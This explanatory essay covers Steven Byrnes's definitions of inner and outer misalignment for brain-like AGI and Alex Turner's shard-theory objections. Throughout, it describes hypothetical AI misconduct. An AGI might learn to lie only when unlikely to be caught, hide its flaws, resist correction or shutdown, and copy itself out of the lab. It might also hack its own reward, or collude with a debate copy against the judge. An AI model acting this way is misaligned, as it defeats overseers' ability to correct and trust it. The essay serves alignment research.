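# Steven Byrnes on inner and outer misalignment in brain-like AGI, and the dispute with shard theory

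## Byrnes's model of the brain and the two definitions built on it

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intended. Researchers commonly divide the problem in two. Outer alignment is about whether the goal people write down for the system matches what they want. Inner alignment is about whether the trained system pursues that written goal. The exact meaning of both terms depends on the kind of AI being discussed.

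Steven Byrnes is a physicist by training who works on AI safety in Boston. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he published in 2022 and last revised in 2026, he asks how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and thinks by the same principles as the human brain.

Byrnes redefines inner and outer misalignment to suit brain-like AGI. Alex Turner and other proponents of shard theory, a rival account of how learned motivations form, think dividing alignment this way is a mistake. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how brain-like AGI is supposed to work.

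### From a thought to a decision

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number (the reward) for how well things are going, and changes to get more reward. His version is model-based, meaning the system predicts where a plan would lead before carrying it out, and actor-critic, meaning one part chooses and another judges. He presents the details as his own beliefs, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

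In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, Byrnes sorts the regions of the brain by whether they learn from scratch. A region learns from scratch if it starts out random or empty, like an untrained neural network, so that everything useful in it comes from experience. The regions that do so form the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum and makes up more than 90% of the brain. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. The genome specifies its circuits, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes expects programmers to write an AGI's Steering Subsystem by hand.

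The genome can wire up a reaction to sugar on the tongue, but not to the idea of a bakery, because nobody is born with that idea and the genome can't identify which neurons will hold it. In Byrnes's model, the middle layer solves this problem. His example is someone sitting downstairs, feeling cold.

1. The Thought Generator, which is roughly the cortex, comes up with a thought: go upstairs and put on the sweater. A thought can equally be a memory or a tune. The senses and the person's knowledge of the world limit what is thinkable at any moment, so someone at a desk in Boston can't think that they are currently scuba-diving off Madagascar.
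2. The Thought Assessors judge it. These are hundreds or perhaps thousands of small learned predictors, and each one guesses a single Steering Subsystem signal that the thought will lead to, such as goosebumps or a release of the stress hormone cortisol. One of them guesses how good the thought is overall, which Byrnes calls its valence. The guesses together form a "scorecard", and a hardwired circuit can use the scorecard even though it could never make sense of the thought.
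3. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger, warmth and so on, and issues the actual valence. While the person climbs the stairs it has no direct evidence either way, so it passes the learned guess straight through. Once the sweater is on, circuits that respond to warmth override the guess with a verdict of their own.
4. High valence keeps the thought going and lets it move the muscles. Low valence ends it, and the Thought Generator tries something else.

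Both parts learn during this process. The Thought Assessors adjust their predictions toward the signals that actually arrived, and the Thought Generator gets better at producing thoughts with high valence.

Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem and the Learning Subsystem to two gears in a single machine. He thinks it is wrong to see them as two agents, with the more primitive Steering Subsystem in control. The Steering Subsystem has no goals for the future and no understanding of the world, and the Learning Subsystem can't sustain a thought that the Steering Subsystem rates poorly.

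### Reward and value

Two parts of this model matter most for alignment. The reward function is the fixed rule in the Steering Subsystem that determines how well things are really going. The value function, also called the critic, is the Thought Assessor that guesses valence. A commenter on Byrnes's early work illustrated the difference with a child on a slide. Suppose the child gets reward for being high up. At the top of the slide, the reward is high but the value is low, because the child is about to be at the bottom.

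The standard way to learn values from rewards is the temporal-difference update:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

V is the current estimate for the situation or plan at hand, and the arrow means that the result on the right replaces V. The reward on this step is r. V′ is the estimate for whatever comes next, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts relative to the present. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse things look after this step than the estimate V.

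A food that someone has never tried starts with an estimated value of 0. If each meal brings a reward of 10 and no reward follows it, so that V′ = 0, then with α = 0.5 the first meal raises the estimate to 0 + 0.5(10 − 0) = 5, the second to 5 + 0.5(10 − 5) = 7.5, and the third to 7.5 + 0.5(10 − 7.5) = 8.75. Value also spreads backward to whatever leads up to the reward. Walking to the restaurant brings no reward itself, but it leads to a meal with a value of 8.75, so with γ = 1 a single update raises the value of the walk from 0 to about 4.4.

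Taken literally, this process is far too slow to explain how people learn. Byrnes calculates that if value moved backward one step at a time, with each step lasting 0.3 seconds, a person would need about ten million vacations before being able to plan one a month ahead. His answer is that an idea can stay active for much longer than one step. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus and still active at the first bite, so one lunch can be enough to attach value to it.

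He also departs from the textbooks on what V estimates. The formula above trains V toward the sum of all future rewards. In the July 2024 version of *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, the fifth post, Byrnes argued that the brain does something closer to predicting the next verdict from the Steering Subsystem, whenever it comes. His evidence was that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterward as one that hurts for 20. This evidence is fairly thin, and a more complicated reward function could produce the same effect, as he acknowledged. He didn't think the choice mattered much for the big picture. When a single reward comes at the end, as with the new food or a game of Go, both rules give the same answer.

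### What "inner" and "outer" meant in 2019

The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which used them for a different situation. A training process searches through many possible models for one that scores well on an objective the programmers chose. Sometimes the model it finds is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches among options for whatever best serves an objective of its own. The two objectives may differ. In the 2019 sense, inner alignment is agreement between the training objective and the model's own objective, and outer alignment is agreement between the training objective and what the programmers wanted.

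The standard example is human evolution. Natural selection favored traits that led to more descendants, but the humans it produced plan for quite different goals and use contraception.

### Byrnes's definitions

*The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post in the series (revised January 2026), redefines both terms using the brain model. Outer alignment is agreement between the designer's intentions and the Steering Subsystem's source code, above all the reward function. An outer-aligned AGI gets more reward when it is doing what the designer intended and less when it isn't. Inner alignment is agreement between that source code and the Thought Assessors. When an inner-aligned AGI's Thought Generator proposes a plan, the value function's estimate reflects the reward that carrying out the plan would bring.

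In the food example, the inner gap after three meals is 10 − 8.75 = 1.25. If the designer had wanted the agent to avoid that food, the reward of 10 would be an outer failure, and further learning would only make the agent want the food more.

An AGI with both kinds of alignment is trying to do what its designer intended, whether that is to obey a supervisor, to share humanity's values, or just to design a better solar cell. Byrnes notes that other researchers call failures of outer alignment "specification gaming" and failures of inner alignment "goal misgeneralization."

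The change of meaning is tied to a view about how people will build AGI. Byrnes contrasts two pictures of this, and the human case can illustrate either one.

| | "Evolution from scratch" | "Genome = ML code" |
|---|---|---|
| What people write | A search process and the objective it uses to score candidates | The learning algorithms and the reward function |
| What the computer works out | A whole agent, including how it learns and what it wants | The contents of the learned parts, including the value function |
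| Human counterpart | Natural selection producing the brain | One person learning over a lifetime |
| Outer alignment compares | Intentions with the search objective | Intentions with the reward function |
| Inner alignment compares | The search objective with the agent's own objective | The reward function with the value function |

Byrnes expects something like the right-hand column, where ML stands for machine learning and the programmers' code corresponds to the genome. The same human trait can count as an inner failure in one column but not in the other. In the left-hand column, a sweet tooth that doesn't help a person leave more descendants is an inner failure, because the person wants something other than what evolution selected for. In the right-hand column, the sweet tooth is part of the reward function, and an inner failure would be someone refusing a dessert they would enjoy.

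Byrnes keeps the old terms, saying that the two usages have "a ton in common" and are more similar than different, though he warns readers not to mix them up. In both, people write a criterion, the criterion shapes something learned, and the learned thing drives behavior. But part of the 2019 worry, that training might produce a planner nobody asked for, doesn't apply to Byrnes's AGI. It is a planner by design, and the open question is what it plans for.

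### An earlier version, and a correction

Both definitions already appear in Byrnes's 2021 post *My AGI Threat Model*. It described an AGI with a learned world-model, value function and planner, plus a "reward function calculator". One alignment problem lay between the programmers' intentions and the reward function, and the other between the reward function and the value function. Byrnes also argued that the value function is bound to differ from the reward function because they take different inputs. The reward function takes whatever its programmers feed it, perhaps the state of a button, while the value function takes concepts from the learned world-model. A person can like the idea that the universe is infinite, which no simple reward function could score. Conversely, nobody can like a pattern they have never conceived of, even if encountering it would be rewarding.

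In the comments on *My AGI Threat Model*, a critic replied that this was beside the point, since reward is about the present, value is about what is coming, and nobody wants the two functions to be equal. The critic said the right test is whether the value function solves the Bellman equation, V = r + γV′ (averaged over what might happen next), or equivalently, whether the prediction error in the temporal-difference update averages to zero. Byrnes agreed that he had been careless, and the post now compares the value function with the *sum* of the reward function. The current definition keeps this correction in the phrase "reward actually expected from executing that plan".

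The critic later suggested that the value function's predictions should be reliable, meaning almost never catastrophically wrong, and not just good on average. This stricter test seems closer to what safety requires, because an estimate can be excellent across a million ordinary plans and still be badly wrong about an important one.

### How contested the neuroscience is

Many researchers reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes gives a roundup of the camps, which he calls caricatured. On his side he counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who has explicitly endorsed a learning-from-scratch cortex, and probably Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George. Many people who build computer models of the cortex also have them learn from scratch. He places most evolutionary psychologists on the other side, including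 Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution equipped the mind with specialized modules. He also puts the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum there, along with anyone who thinks of evolution as "pretraining" the cortex. Several of these placements are his guesses about what people would say.

If the opponents are right, some human motives might be present in the cortex from birth, neither part of a separate reward function nor learned from one, and Byrnes's two definitions would have no obvious place for them. People would then be a poorer guide to how such an AGI turns out. The definitions would still apply to any machine that engineers build with a hand-written reward function and a value function that starts out random, and the biology doesn't prevent them from building one. Byrnes would need a third category only if the engineers also copied the innate modules.

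The other objection is to the value signal. There is evidence for something like this signal, since some dopamine neurons respond much as the prediction error in the temporal-difference update would. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* counts this parallel among the findings that made the brain a model for early deep learning. But the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (April 2021), argue that for many choices the brain may not compute values at all. Neurons whose activity tracks value might be signaling attention, vigor or a planned action, since all of these rise and fall with value. Different ways of measuring how much someone values a thing give inconsistent answers. People can also stably prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single scale of value allows. And simple rules that involve no valuation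 predict choices well. One such rule is to compare options on one feature and move to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. Hayden and Niv propose instead that brains mostly learn directly what to do.

By "value" Hayden and Niv mean the worth of a single item on a common scale, which corresponds to r in the update and not exactly to V, Byrnes's value function. Their objection still applies to him, because adding up rewards of different kinds requires a common scale, and he holds that putting everything into a common currency is the only practical way to make good foresighted decisions. Hayden and Niv deny that the brain does this by default, though they allow that it can calculate values when it needs to. That concession helps Byrnes somewhat, since he is worried about deliberate, long-range planning rather than everyday choices such as which brand of tuna to buy.

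If they were right even about planning, the definition of outer alignment would still apply, because a designer's intentions can still match or fail to match a reward function. But inner alignment compares the reward function with an estimate inside the agent, and there would no longer be an estimate to check before the agent acts. One could redefine inner alignment by behavior, as whether the agent chooses what the reward function would score highest.

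In a less drastic revision, Mahajan and Seymour's *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (2025) keeps a value signal but proposes that dopamine trains it on reward together with a penalty for departing from a default pattern of behavior. On that account, even a perfectly learned value function could differ from expected reward, and a brain-like AGI that copied the scheme would then be inner-misaligned by Byrnes's definition.

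## What goes wrong on each side, and where Byrnes says the split breaks down

Byrnes thinks that by default a brain-like AGI would have severe problems of both kinds, and that even small errors could be dangerous. In *The technical alignment problem* he gives two reasons. One is Goodhart's law, under which an agent that optimizes hard for a measure of what people want will deliver what the measure captures at the expense of everything else they value. The other is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different long-term goals to call for the same intermediate steps. An AGI that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to invent a better solar cell both have reason to gain money, copy themselves and stop people from switching them off.

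Today's researchers fix such problems by trial and error. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an AI agent scored points by spinning in circles instead of following the course as its programmers wanted. They could turn it off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this method to keep working until an agent plans well enough to treat the programmers' corrections as an obstacle. It would then have reason to hide the problem until they could no longer step in.

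### When the reward function is wrong

Suppose a team has decided how an AGI should act and described it in a 700-page philosophy book. The team still has to write code that issues a reward, and Byrnes thinks nobody has any idea how to turn such a book into that code. Researchers instead look for something they can score, and hope it is safe and close enough to what they want.

His example is AI safety via debate, in which two copies of an AI argue opposite sides of a question. Building an AI that argues for the wrong answer seems perverse, but "+1 for winning" is easy to write, and nobody knows how to write a reward for giving the right answer to a question whose answer they don't know. Training on questions with known answers might help, though the AI could learn to give whatever answer the programmer will *think* is right.

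The scheme depends on truth tending to win debates and on the two copies keeping each other in check. Byrnes doubts the second part. One copy might discover how to hack the other during the debate, or both might hack the judge so that both get the reward. An inner failure could also defeat the scheme. If training leaves the copies wanting something other than victory, they presumably want the same thing and can collaborate to get it.

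Designers sometimes have to reward something they don't ultimately care about. Byrnes thinks an AGI may need an innate curiosity drive to become capable at all, but a sufficiently curious AGI might prefer covering the Earth in computers that calculate digits of π to leaving room for people. He thinks programmers can probably turn curiosity off once the AGI is intelligent enough, and that doing so would eventually make it more capable. But it's hard to know when to do this, and they might have to find the right moment by experimenting on systems that could be trying to deceive them.

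### When the value function is wrong

Many different value functions fit the rewards an agent has actually received, always including one that values the arrival of reward itself. These functions assign different values to plans the agent has never tried, and an intelligent agent keeps coming up with such plans. The value function can only judge a new plan by matching pieces of it to older thoughts. If the estimate is wrong, the reward will correct it only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself out of the lab.

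Byrnes's favorite example is a penalty for lying. He writes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025) that "negative reward for lying" and "negative reward for getting caught lying" are the same thing, because the penalty comes only when someone catches the lie.

For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 2 for every lie and a penalty of 10 if overseers catch it. Where they catch 90% of lies, the average reward for lying is 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −7. Where they catch 5%, it is 2 − 0.05 × 10 = +1.5. A value function that treats all lies alike will mispredict both cases, so further learning pushes it to distinguish them. The agent ends up disliking the lies that overseers usually catch and liking the others. Raising the penalty to 100 would make lying unattractive even at a 5% risk of being caught, but an undetectable lie would still bring a reward of 2.

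*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (July 2025) considers several ways to prevent this. Overseers could set traps, offering the AI fake chances to misbehave and punishing it when it takes one. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. The prisoner learns which attempts fail, but if a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, he will still leave. Another hope is that "follow the rules" is a simpler lesson than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", and that learning favors simple lessons. Byrnes replies that game-playing AI already handles such exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

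A commenter on the July 2025 post objected that oversight doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit it. The numbers above support this, since lying is no longer worthwhile once overseers catch more than 20% of every kind of lie. But a capable agent can look for the kinds they miss. Byrnes granted that AI assistants might keep a comparably powerful AI from drifting very far toward scheming. He still expects the powerful AI to want to break rules whenever it is sure it can get away with it, though he doesn't claim that it will ever be sure.

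*The technical alignment problem* lists the lying case under inner alignment, because the record of rewards may fit both motives. But once the agent has gained from some undetected lies, its estimate of +1.5 is correct. By Byrnes's definition the agent is then inner-aligned and the fault is in the reward function, so the case has become one of outer misalignment.

Other inner failures come from giving credit to the wrong thing. If Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, the victim will become nervous around Jessa. Superstitions arise in the same way. The agent also gives credit to the wrong thing when it has no concept that matches what the reward function responds to, which is certain to happen early in training.

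Even a correctly placed value can go wrong when the agent's concepts change, which Byrnes calls an ontological crisis. Someone whose goal in life is to get into heaven may lose their faith and find that the goal no longer refers to anything. An AGI might want to do what its supervisor wants, then learn enough psychology to see that the supervisor's wants contradict each other and vary with context. This can happen long after training. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, comes to believe that everything is conscious, and stops valuing human lives above rocks.

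The agent may also interfere with its own learning. An AGI could want to obey the law without wanting to have that desire, and would then have a motive to change itself. Byrnes doesn't think this is the default, because an agent that wants to obey the law will usually want to keep the desire that leads it to do so.

The same tendency makes bad goals hard to fix. An AGI with the wrong goals will usually want to protect them from correction, unless it is corrigible, meaning it wants people to stay informed and able to turn it off or change it. Its value function starts out random, so it can't be corrigible from the beginning. Byrnes therefore sees a "terrifying handoff" between an early period, when the AGI is too incompetent to manipulate its own training, and a later one, when it could but hopefully doesn't want to.

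### The untried drug

Byrnes finds the clearest cases of inner misalignment in people. Many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. In *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he describes this as a conflict between the reward function, which would reward taking the drug, and the value function, which rates taking it as bad and determines what the person does.

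Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person values taking the drug at −3, though the reward would be +10. They never take it, so they never get the reward and the value stays at −3. If they took it once, the update rule from the food example, with α = 0.5 and no later reward, would change the value to −3 + 0.5(10 − (−3)) = +3.5, and they would then want the drug.

The person is glad to have stayed away, and most people would say they were right. Byrnes still counts this as inner misalignment because he defines it by comparing the estimate with the reward, and the estimate of −3 is 13 below the reward of +10. The agent's approval doesn't affect the classification, since any agent approves of its choices by its own current values. He asks readers to take the position of a programmer who wrote the reward function and finds the agent avoiding what that function rewards. Some people go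 further and change the reward itself, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram or an opioid addict takes naltrexone. If an AGI did this, a programmer would find it hard to predict what it would end up pursuing.

The example assumes that the harm of addiction doesn't cancel out the pleasure. If years of withdrawal and misery brought the total reward down to −3, the person's estimate would be accurate and there would be no misalignment. Byrnes's point requires only that some drug be good in terms of innate reward but bad in terms of what the person cares about.

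Inner misalignment can therefore be useful. If the designer also disapproves of the drug, the reward of +10 is an outer misalignment, but the inaccurate value function keeps the agent from seeking that reward. The two errors cancel out until the agent tries a dose.

### Where the split stops working

Wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal, turns this oddity into a dilemma. If the value function predicts reward perfectly, the agent will find it extremely attractive to hack the Steering Subsystem and set the reward to its maximum, and will do so. If the value function fails to predict that reward, the agent is inner-misaligned by definition.

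In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes sets the two categories aside and asks whether each update brings the value function closer to what the designer intended. An update that makes "I will secretly hack into my own Steering Subsystem" more appealing improves the value function's prediction of reward, so it counts as a gain in inner alignment, but Byrnes still doesn't want it. This seems right, but it concedes a lot, because it means perfect inner alignment is only worth having if the reward function is right about everything, including what happens when someone tampers with it.

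One commenter took the opposite view and preferred an agent that closely matches its reward function, even at some risk of wireheading, over one with its own goals. The commenter thought large datasets of human values, used early in training, could make the reward function good enough. Byrnes is much less hopeful about writing such a function and considers wireheading dangerous in every case.

The split also assumes what Byrnes calls behaviorist rewards, which depend only on an agent's outward behavior and the state of the world. Nearly every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist, including those for winning at chess or balancing a pole. A non-behaviorist reward depends partly on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity is one example, and a penalty given whenever a tool for reading the AGI's thoughts detects a plan to deceive would be another. Byrnes believes human compassion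 also works through rewards for thoughts.

Byrnes calls misalignment outer when the reward function rewards the wrong *behavior*, but *Reward Function Design* says the split "stops being such a useful abstraction" once rewards attach to thoughts. The deception penalty suggests why. If the AGI's concepts shift during learning and the tool no longer recognizes its plans to deceive, the reward function gives the wrong rewards. That is an outer failure, but its cause is a change in the learned part of the system, where inner failures are supposed to occur. A programmer couldn't check whether the reward function matched the intention without also examining what the AGI had learned.

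Byrnes's split between inner and outer misalignment works best for AGI designs with behaviorist rewards, which he believes always lead to bad misalignment. He thinks non-behaviorist rewards are the only hope, but they don't guarantee alignment either. A commenter on the scheming post suggested that an AI could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity just as it learns to hide its lies. Byrnes partly agreed, noting that his pessimistic argument applies fully to some non-behaviorist rewards, such as curiosity.

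Finally, the split is a limited guide to solutions, because interpretability, the study of what is going on inside a trained system, could help with both halves of the problem. In a plan that Byrnes sketched in 2023, programmers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the AGI and set its value very high by hand. That would connect their intention directly to the AGI's motives, without relying on a reward function to teach it. Byrnes still calls the split "an excellent starting point", but he concludes that researchers shouldn't expect to find one solution for outer alignment and an unrelated one for inner alignment.

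### Updating desires too much or too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes describes the same problems in terms of two kinds of learning over time. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches someone a fact without giving them a new desire, while trying an activity and loving it does give them one. The second kind of learning "sculpts" an agent's desires to fit its reward function. The longer it continues, the more closely they fit, even where the reward function is wrong.

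On this account, specification gaming happens when updates make an agent's desires worse, and goal misgeneralization happens when desires go wrong for lack of an update. The drug example contains both. Before the first dose, the value of −3 doesn't match the reward because no update has happened yet. If the reward function was a mistake, the update to +3.5 does the harm.

With too much sculpting, the agent exploits edge cases. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the agent can get it by kidnapping people's families. Byrnes's one small consolation is that people can read the reward function and work out some of the strategies it would reward.

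Too little sculpting makes the outcome harder to foresee. If an AGI locks in its desires partway through training, the result depends on which ones it acquired first, and perhaps even on its random starting values. Byrnes considers this path-dependence a minor problem. He worries more about how the AGI will extend a fuzzy concept to situations unlike any it has met. An AGI that values being helpful might wonder whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which fits some meanings of "helpful" and clashes with others. A person would think it over and keep consulting their innate social reactions. An AGI without such reactions might form a preference almost at random, do nothing, or build new concepts that it doesn't care about.

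Byrnes argues that people easily underestimate this danger because words like "flourishing" partly just mean "good". People use their whole moral sense to judge whether some strange future counts as flourishing, so the concept seems to extend well. A commenter replied that models like Claude Opus already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes attributes this mainly to imitating human writing, which he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to do. He expects failures of this kind to be blatant, but admits that this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it."

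Byrnes doubts that stopping early would solve the problem of too much sculpting, because an agent probably wouldn't learn good desires before bad ones. Early stopping is a standard technique in machine learning, and it works when a model learns the true pattern before the noise. But "don't mislead people" seems no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require a model of what other people believe. He thinks an agent would learn the second one first, because it is tied to people's annoyance, which the agent can observe right away. Stopping early would then preserve a bad motive that was there from the first update.

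A pause would have to be selective to be useful. In the 2023 plan, for example, other desires could keep changing as long as none grew strong enough to compete with the one the programmers had put in. An AGI might also protect its own desires, as Byrnes does by never smoking. Whether programmers should welcome this depends on whether they like those desires.

Byrnes calls the 2025 version complementary to the original split. The original compares an agent's value function with its reward function at a given moment, and it implies that a closer match is always better. The 2025 version drops that implication. It treats wireheading as the extreme case of too much sculpting and the avoided drug as a case of too little, and it explains why fixing one problem tends to worsen the other. Byrnes also thinks the 2025 version extends more naturally to systems without a separate value function.

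A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* pointed out that there may be no right amount of updating, because an agent can have the problems of too little and too much at once. The same AGI could have learned exactly which lies go undetected and still have a badly mistaken view of something it has never tried.

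## The case of Turner and shard theory against the split

Byrnes keeps the inner-outer split as a starting point, though he notes exceptions. Alex Turner thinks researchers would usually do better without it, and his reasons draw on shard theory, a theory of how people come to have values.

Turner, then a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, a PhD student in computer science. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) presented it in a series of posts titled *Shard Theory*. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), described its focus as what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) uses the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as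 deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over many such events, these thoughts build up into a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts, in this case around friends. According to shard theory, a person's values are such influences.

### What reward does to an agent

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained with rewards probably won't end up caring mainly about reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot is thinking about trash, so the button strengthens its habit of finding trash and putting it away. When the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no motive to press it, because its decisions come from caring about trash. It can also foresee that pressing the button repeatedly would make it care about the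 button instead. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading for the same reason.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects as much as it favors getting reward.

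In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this works only if reward and task completion match perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on human feedback, which could almost always do slightly better by working out what the human will reward. If human raters wrongly reject one good answer in 100, an agent that always does the task properly earns reward 99% of the time, while an agent that caters to the raters' mistakes can earn it every time. Christiano expects training to favor the second kind of agent in the long run. Richard Ngo thought an agent might still settle on other goals before it had explored enough to discover this advantage.

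Part of Turner's case was that reward can't strengthen an agent's thoughts about reward early in training, because the agent doesn't have any yet. He later withdrew this argument for large language models, which are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, have since found that a model became more sensitive to its grader's preferences during training.

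In September 2023 Turner also limited the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without predicting where a plan would lead. The writer gwern disagreed with him more broadly, arguing that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum. Byrnes's AGI is model-based, so it falls outside Turner's limit, although Turner originally expected the main lessons to carry over. Turner also makes a separate claim that reward isn't a statement of what the designer wants, which he thinks holds for any algorithm that uses reward to calculate its updates.

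### Diamonds and evaluations of diamonds

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (December 2022), Turner attacks the split on the basis of that claim. He describes a common alignment plan in which designers capture what they want in a reward or loss function (a loss is a score that training is meant to lower), train the AI with it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing it. He took the plan from an interview with Christiano, who later told him that the reward needn't match what people want exactly, only closely enough that the agent couldn't predict where the two differ.

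Suppose the designers want an AI that makes diamonds. The AI has to choose among plans, so it seems to need a grader, perhaps a simulation of a very intelligent person who estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The designers train the AI to look for the plans with the highest grades. If they succeed completely, Turner argues, their AI cares about grades rather than diamonds. If the best honest plan would produce 1,000 diamonds and gets a grade of 1,000, but a trick plan would produce none and fool the simulated person into estimating a million, the AI will choose the trick plan.

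An AI that cares about diamonds has no reason to use the trick, because the trick produces no diamonds. Its motives might be learned routines, such as heading for a diamond whenever one is nearby. It may still evaluate plans, as people do when they use gut feelings to decide how to spend an evening. But someone who wants a fun evening uses a good gut feeling about a plan only as a means of finding the fun.

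To make the grade-seeking AI safe, designers would need what Turner calls robust grading, an evaluation rule that stays correct when a very capable agent optimizes against it. He is 95% confident that such rules will always have inputs that fool them, because the number of possible plans is enormous and real-world tasks have unclear boundaries. He doesn't think a grader that gets smarter along with the AI would solve this, because at every stage it would have to judge correctly every plan the AI was smart enough to consider. He would rather avoid designs in which one part of the machine tries to trick another.

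Nobody has found a robust grading rule even for making diamonds, or for duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else. These goals are far simpler than human values, so Turner suspects the difficulty comes from robust grading itself. He admits the failures look at first like evidence that alignment is hard, but he thinks they are also evidence that researchers have framed the problem badly.

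A commenter on the December essay replied that reward still has to track the intended thing in new situations that follow naturally from how the world works, because training will keep producing them. For example, the AI might hide a diamond from its evaluators, or the designers might accidentally reward it for cubic zirconium. Such errors could teach it to value something slightly different from diamonds. In the commenter's view, reward needn't cope with freak inputs, such as a sequence of flashing lights that brainwashes people into wanting to kick puppies.

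Turner's side answered that only the rewards an agent actually receives can shape it. A reward function may have a disastrous maximum somewhere, but this does no harm if training never reaches it. This requires much less of the reward function than robust grading does. The commenter's worry remains, though, because the agent does receive the reward for cubic zirconium.

### The chisel and the statue

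Turner thinks of reward and loss as tools for changing a network. Each reward slightly alters the network's computations, and so how it will act in new situations. In his view, a reward function doesn't have to look like the goal, just as a sculptor's chisel doesn't have to look like the statue.

Turner gives the example of a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer may start by giving the dog a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground. Lifted paws aren't the trainer's goal, but the treat makes the dog more likely to lift them again, which is a step toward standing on command. Someone who judged the early treats by whether they expressed the trainer's goal would call them a mistake. Turner also borrows a comparison with childrearing from David Udell. Parents can encourage behavior in a child that they wouldn't want an adult to pursue with full intelligence, and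 it would be odd to plan a childhood that stayed safe no matter how brilliantly the child exploited its rules.

Some schemes that look hopeless as goals might then work as rewards. If an AI's goal were to make people smile, it could end up forcing them to. But Turner doesn't think anyone knows what would happen if designers rewarded an AI whenever it made them smile. The scheme is doomed only if no likely course of training on smiles would produce values that include caring about people. Turner isn't recommending it, but he objects that researchers discuss elaborate schemes such as AI safety via debate when they can't yet say what this simple one would do.

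The chisel view also implies that early and middle training matter most, because the designers' rewards would hardly matter once the AI was superintelligent. It could secretly set its learning rate to zero if it wanted to stay as it was, or set the reward itself if it wanted to change.

Turner accepts some uses of the ordinary view, on which training makes a network good at getting reward. For chess, where a computer can check who won, he would reward winning. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, compares the ordinary view to Newtonian mechanics and the chisel view to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with.

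Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", questioned how new the argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* was. He commented on the post that he and his co-authors had already understood reward as reinforcing computations, and that their account of deceptive AI depended on that understanding. He considered calling reward an "objective" only a choice of words. Turner accepted that they had understood the mechanism, but said he kept having to correct people who reasoned as though they didn't understand it.

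A reviewer of the December essay granted that robust grading is very hard and that loss works like a chisel, but couldn't see why this made alignment easier. The reviewer argued that if reward doesn't determine what an AI wants, designers have even less control over the result, and may get an AI with bizarre values that nobody could predict from its training. Turner agrees that people can control a reward function far better than they can control the values an AI learns from it.

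Turner's best answer is that the original plan has the same problem. An AI that cares only about its reward function would also need a particular internal structure, and nobody has explained in detail what that structure is or how to produce it. Both approaches require designers to predict what training will build, but Turner's doesn't also require robust grading, which makes it easier if designers can learn to make such predictions. Turner doubted that they would have a precise theory in time, and said he would become more pessimistic if the chisel view hadn't led to new, experimentally verified findings within about a year.

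### Human values as inner alignment failures

A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't doing what would best activate his reward circuitry. Turner infers that earlier rewards built the soldier's loyalty and patriotism, and that these now drive him directly. These values are inner alignment failures relative to the reward circuitry that produced them. Turner would say much the same about altruism or caring for one's family. This differs from the usual point about evolution and contraception because Turner compares a person's values with the reward system in that person's own brain.

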